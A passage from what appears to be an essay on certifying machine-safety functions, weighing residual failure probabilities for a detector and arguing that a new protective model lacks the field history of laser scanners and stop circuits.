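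or one in a hundred. If the assessor has good reason to believe that even a bad detector would miss no more than one approach in a thousand, the figure falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. That is still eleven times the rate claimed.

Defenders of safety cases can fairly reply that conventional certification leaves the same doubt unstated, since a PFH doesn't measure systematic faults. But the doubt is larger for a new protective model. Engineers have used laser scanners and stop circuits for decades and have had many chances to discover their faults. A new model has no such history, and each change to its weights would start the record again.
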